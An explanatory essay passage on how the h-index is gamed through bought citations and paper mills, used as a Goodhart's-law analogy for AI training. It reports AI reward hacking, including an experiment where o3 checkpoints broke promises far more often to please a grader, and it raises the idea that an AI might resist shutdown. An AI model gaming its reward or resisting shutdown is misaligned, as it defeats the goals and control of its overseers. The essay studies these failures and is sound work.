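Databases and publishers have responded mostly by excluding people and journals. Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers and removes candidates whose records look manipulated. In 2023 it excluded more than 1,000 candidates and the entire field of mathematics. That year's list still included one of the reviewers whom Oviedo-García accuses of demanding citations.

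In 2025 Clarivate also penalized 20 journals by withholding their impact factors for excessive self-citation and citation stacking, in which journals inflate one another's citation counts, according to Retraction Watch's *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year* (2025). The publisher Wiley bought Hindawi, whose journals had published many papers suspected of coming from paper mills. Wiley then retracted nearly 11,000 papers and closed 19 journals over two years, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026).

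These penalties don't necessarily lower anyone's h-index. When one preprint server deleted the fictional author's papers, Ibrahim and colleagues found that Google Scholar kept counting the citations in them. The sellers that Richardson studied took advantage of this by deleting their fake papers once Google Scholar had indexed them, which also hid the evidence. Google Scholar removed Larry's papers after a week but left the fake papers that cited the seller's customers. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign of better safeguards almost a year later.

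Detection tools are designed to find manipulation that exclusions miss. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. They multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. A scientist with a c²-index of 40 who gets 10% of all their citations from those 40 papers scores 4. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals scored above 5. The measure works because sellers put many citations to the same customer in each paper. A seller with 50 customers could evade it by citing each of them once in every fake paper, so that every customer would have a c²-index of 1.

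Discover's *When scientific citations go rogue* describes "sneaked references", which are added to the data that citation databases read but not to the paper itself. One researcher gained 1,564 citations this way, according to Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers and make for fake metrics* (2023). *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, suggests that generative AI has reduced the demand for paid writing, and reports that paper mills increasingly offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

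Punishing researchers who benefit from fake citations risks punishing innocent people, because anyone can add citations to someone else's record. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that seem designed to inflate citation counts. The researchers who gained most deny any involvement and say they reported the articles themselves. One of the investigators told The Scientist, in *Fake authors, real citations*, that someone could automate such a scheme to give a colleague fake citations. A committee that finds fake citations on a candidate's record cannot tell from the citations alone whether the candidate paid for them.

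## How AI alignment writers use the h-index, and whether the evidence supports them

Developers who train AI systems face much the same problem as a hiring committee. They want a model to be helpful and honest, but they cannot measure those qualities directly, so they train it to raise a score that stands in for them, as the h-index stands in for good research. In one common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to increase the approval that the second model predicts.

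If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the model can raise its score with padding and flattery. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test signal without doing what its designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to compression. They argue that one score cannot capture everything people value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward. The h-index also compresses information, so two physicists can both have an h-index of 40, one from papers written with a few colleagues and the other from papers with thousands of authors.

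### Who uses the example

Several alignment writers use citation or publication counts as an example of a flawed proxy, but few name the h-index. The main exception is *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), which uses it as its one extended example of a badly chosen metric. Manheim argues that "scientific output" is too vague a goal to measure, that Hirsch chose the index largely because the data were easy to get, and that the incentives it creates make the problem worse. He wrongly states that Hirsch left those incentives "entirely unmentioned". Hirsch warned about strategic self-citation in 2005, though he underestimated its effect. Manheim's article is about metrics in general and discusses AI only briefly.

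El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, list citation counts and "other controversial indexes" as proxies for being a good scientist. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a department that maximizes its publication count and so floods journals with variations of the same paper. The *Goodhart's Law* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes researchers who split one paper into three to win promotion.

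Other introductions for readers interested in AI use older stories. GreaterWrong's *Goodhart’s Law* describes a Soviet factory that raised its output figures by making tiny shoes. The AI Safety Book describes people in Hanoi who collected a bounty on rats by cutting off their tails, while the rat population grew. The h-index seems to be used less often than either example, but it has the advantage of decades of data.

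Outside alignment, Mind Matters' *Goodhart's Law and Scientific Innovation in Academia* (2023) points out that 5,882 living scientists have an h-index of at least 100, higher than Charles Darwin (97), Niels Bohr (70) or Richard Feynman (59). This is weak evidence of gaming, because far more people now publish and cite papers than in Darwin's time. Wikiwand's *Goodhart's law*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives a better example. It reports that the correlation between h and scientific awards has fallen since the index came into wide use, though the fall may have causes other than Goodhart's law.

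### Four ways the index can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. They do not discuss the h-index, but it can illustrate all four:

| Mechanism | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses large errors | A committee picks the highest h and gets someone from a field that cites heavily |
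| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme scores | Many of the highest h-indices in physics belong to members of huge collaborations |
| Causal | The evaluator's own action changes the score but not the goal | A university pays to publicize every paper its staff write |
| Adversarial | People with their own aims act on the score | Italian professors cite themselves more once citations count toward promotion |

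The regressional effect is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Suppose that quality accounts for half of the variance in candidates' h-indices, and unrelated factors, such as luck, a longer career or a field with more citations, account for the rest. Leiden Madtrics' *Halt the h-index* lists the last two among the index's faults. If both parts are normally distributed, a candidate whose h is 10 points above average owes, on average, only 5 of those points to quality. The committee should still prefer her to a candidate with a lower h, but it should expect lower quality than her score suggests.

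In the causal example, good papers tend to become widely known and then widely cited, so citations are some evidence of quality. Once the university publicizes all its papers, the weaker ones gain citations too, and citation counts become less reliable evidence of which papers are good.

A committee causes regressional and extremal effects just by choosing people with high scores, even if researchers are honest and do not change their behavior. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* likewise explains that a powerful AI system with no intention of cheating will still select cases where the measure overstates the true value, because those cases score well. Adversarial effects occur only when someone responds to the measure. These effects therefore need different remedies. Adjusting for field can help a committee compare a biologist with a mathematician, which removing self-citations does not do, but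 it leaves bought citations in the count.

### Why the size of the errors matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how much harm selection can do. They model the measure as

M = G + error

where M is the score, G is the true goal and the error is everything else that affects the score. They then keep only the top scorers and ask whether those with a higher M still tend to have a higher G.

Whether stricter selection finds better candidates depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. The correlation between M and G among the top scorers then weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter, and the selected candidates keep getting better. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are uncommon but not negligible, stricter selection can lead to worse candidates.

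For example, suppose that a candidate's score is their quality, which runs from 0 to 1, plus an error, and that a committee shortlists everyone who scores at least 10. Suppose also that the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, in which errors above any large value exceed it by a third on average. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to make the shortlist. Such errors average 12, so shortlisted candidates of quality 1 have an average score of 13. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 13.3, so shortlisted candidates of quality 0 have an average score of 13.3. Fewer weak candidates make the shortlist, but those who do score higher on average, so a committee that picks the top of the list favors them.

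El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect. In a weak one, further selection is useless but harmless. Even when the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive if the errors follow a power law. If the errors are normally distributed, that threshold is about one candidate in 50 billion, according to their approximate formula.

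If quality has a heavier tail than the errors, however, the measure works very well at the top, because the highest scores go mostly to the best researchers. It is hard to tell which case applies to the h-index, because measuring its errors would require an independent measure of good research. Its design gives some protection against large errors, since one paper adds at most one point however often it is cited. But joining a huge collaboration or buying citations in bulk can add many points at once.

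This model also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. Gaming may violate that assumption, because weaker candidates have more reason to inflate their scores. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case without this assumption, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Maximizing the measure then drives the expected value of the goal to its minimum. But when the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, maximizing the measure keeps improving the goal even if error and goal are related.

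### Has the h-index stopped working?

The best evidence on this comes from Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. They compared how 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) ranked by h-index and by number of awards, such as Nobel Prizes and national academy memberships. They repeated the comparison for each year, using data from both Scopus and Google Scholar.

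Their main statistic, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of items that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a tau of 0.27 would mean that about 64% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and 0.16 would mean 58%.

| Correlation with awards (Kendall's tau) | Earlier year | 2019 |
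|---|---|---|
| h-index, average of all fields and both databases | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 |
| h-frac, same average | 0.28 (1989) | 0.32 |
| h-index, physics in Scopus | about 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 |

The h-index also became worse at predicting awards. The average correlation between researchers' h-indices and their awards five years later fell from 0.32 for h-indices in 2004 to 0.24 for those in 2014.

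The fractional h-index, or h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before applying the usual rule. If each paper in the earlier eight-paper example had two authors, the researcher's h would still be 5, but her h-frac would be 3. Koltun and Hafner link the decline of h to longer author lists, which h-frac corrects for. The highly cited physicists in their Scopus data averaged 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Those in the largest collaborations commonly had an h above 80 but an h-frac below 20. The decline persisted when Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so they regard these collaborations as an extreme case of a broader trend.

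The stability of h-frac is evidence against cheating as the main cause. Dividing citations among authors does not remove self-citations or bought ones, so if these had caused the decline, h-frac should have declined too. However, Koltun and Hafner did not study self-citation, and one kind of gaming would produce the same pattern as their explanation. The h-index gives every author full credit, which encourages researchers to add colleagues who contributed little and receive the same favor in return. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned in 1981 that full credit for all was "a very cheap way of increasing apparent productivity". But large physics experiments list all their members as a matter of policy. The fall in correlation is real, but it is not clear evidence of Goodhart's law because the data do not separate traded favors from such policies.

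The h-index could still be useful for comparing ordinary job applicants, despite the correlation of zero among top physicists. Everyone in the sample was highly cited, and correlations tend to be weaker within a group chosen for high scores, as the M = G + error model predicts. The decline also appeared in the less cited half of the sample, but even those people were among the most cited in their fields. In psychology, *How Well Do Bibliometric Indicators Correlate With Scientific Eminence?* reanalyzed older data and found a strong association (a standardized coefficient of 0.70) between scholars' reputation and a composite of publication and citation measures, rather than h itself.

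Awards are also a proxy. Most members of a 3,000-person experiment will never win an individual prize, however good their work is, so part of the decline may reflect a mismatch between team science and awards for individuals.

### How researchers differ from trained models

Experimenters can test an AI model's response to incentives more directly than anyone can test a scientist's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training, none of which had received safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two preferences are reversed. They then gave the copies a task that could be completed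 only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. A separate experiment compared an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. The o3 results don't measure how the released o3 behaves, because developers normally add safety training before release.

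The Italian studies are the closest equivalent for researchers, and they found a much milder response. The best estimate was a 9.5% increase in self-citation, and many professors did not increase theirs at all. The figures are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Scientists usually care about their subject before they learn about the h-index. Colleagues read their work, reviewers can reject it, and obvious cheating can put their careers at risk. Scientists also face only a few promotion decisions in their working lives, whereas training adjusts a model's behavior after each batch of scored attempts.

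Neth describes what could happen without such restraints, using a mathematical model adapted from earlier work on AI. In the model, a system with limited resources maximizes a proxy that omits some of what people value. If it continues long enough, it drives everything the proxy omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources used there could have raised the proxy instead. In his example, a department would end up with many papers of no significance. He expects the problem to be worse for AI, because training applies strong pressure and one system may serve people worldwide.

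*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "Goodhart's law" for cases in which pursuing a proxy first improves the true goal and then, past some point, makes it worse. The studies of the h-index show people inflating their scores and the index becoming less informative, but they do not show that research itself improved and then declined. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) examines whether failures of this kind in academia, machine learning and elsewhere share one mechanism. According to a summary from the University of Bonn (2023), they do, but pressure on a measure need not make it useless, because other forces, such as market competition, can limit the damage.

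Academia can also resemble AI training even if no one tries to game the h-index. If departments keep hiring people with a high h, researchers whose habits happen to raise it will get more of the jobs and teach more of the students, so their habits can spread.

### The case for better proxies

Committees and AI developers both need to judge more work than they can examine closely. Neth accepts that proxies are useful for this reason, and Manheim warns against abandoning measurement just because people exploit it. He suggests combining several measures with peer judgment, keeping the exact formula secret, choosing it after the work is done, or setting part of it at random. But candidates may consider a secret or random formula unfair, and an evaluator who chooses the formula afterward can choose one that favors a preferred candidate.

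Manheim also suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximize. Italy's rules set thresholds for three indicators, but professors could raise two of them by citing themselves, and self-citation increased most among those who had not yet qualified. Manheim anticipates both problems, noting that extra measures help little if the same trick works on all of them and that people below a minimum still have a reason to game it.

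He also suggests imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. Koltun and Hafner recommend h-frac as a replacement for h and note that physicists with the highest h-frac still collaborate. But h-frac kept its correlation with awards during years when few people had any reason to raise it, much as h did before 2005. If committees adopted h-frac, researchers could raise their scores by leaving a junior colleague off a paper, and they could still raise them by buying citations. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) proposes new scores based on how closely researchers are connected to the people who cite them, and predicts that if evaluators adopted these scores, researchers would solicit citations from strangers and avoid citing relevant work by coauthors.

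Neth's most practical proposal is to pursue a proxy only while results on the real goal seem to be improving, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires a check that does not depend on the score, such as having experts read a sample of the papers. It also requires the ability to stop. A university can drop the h-index at any time, but Neth points out that an AI system might resist being switched off.
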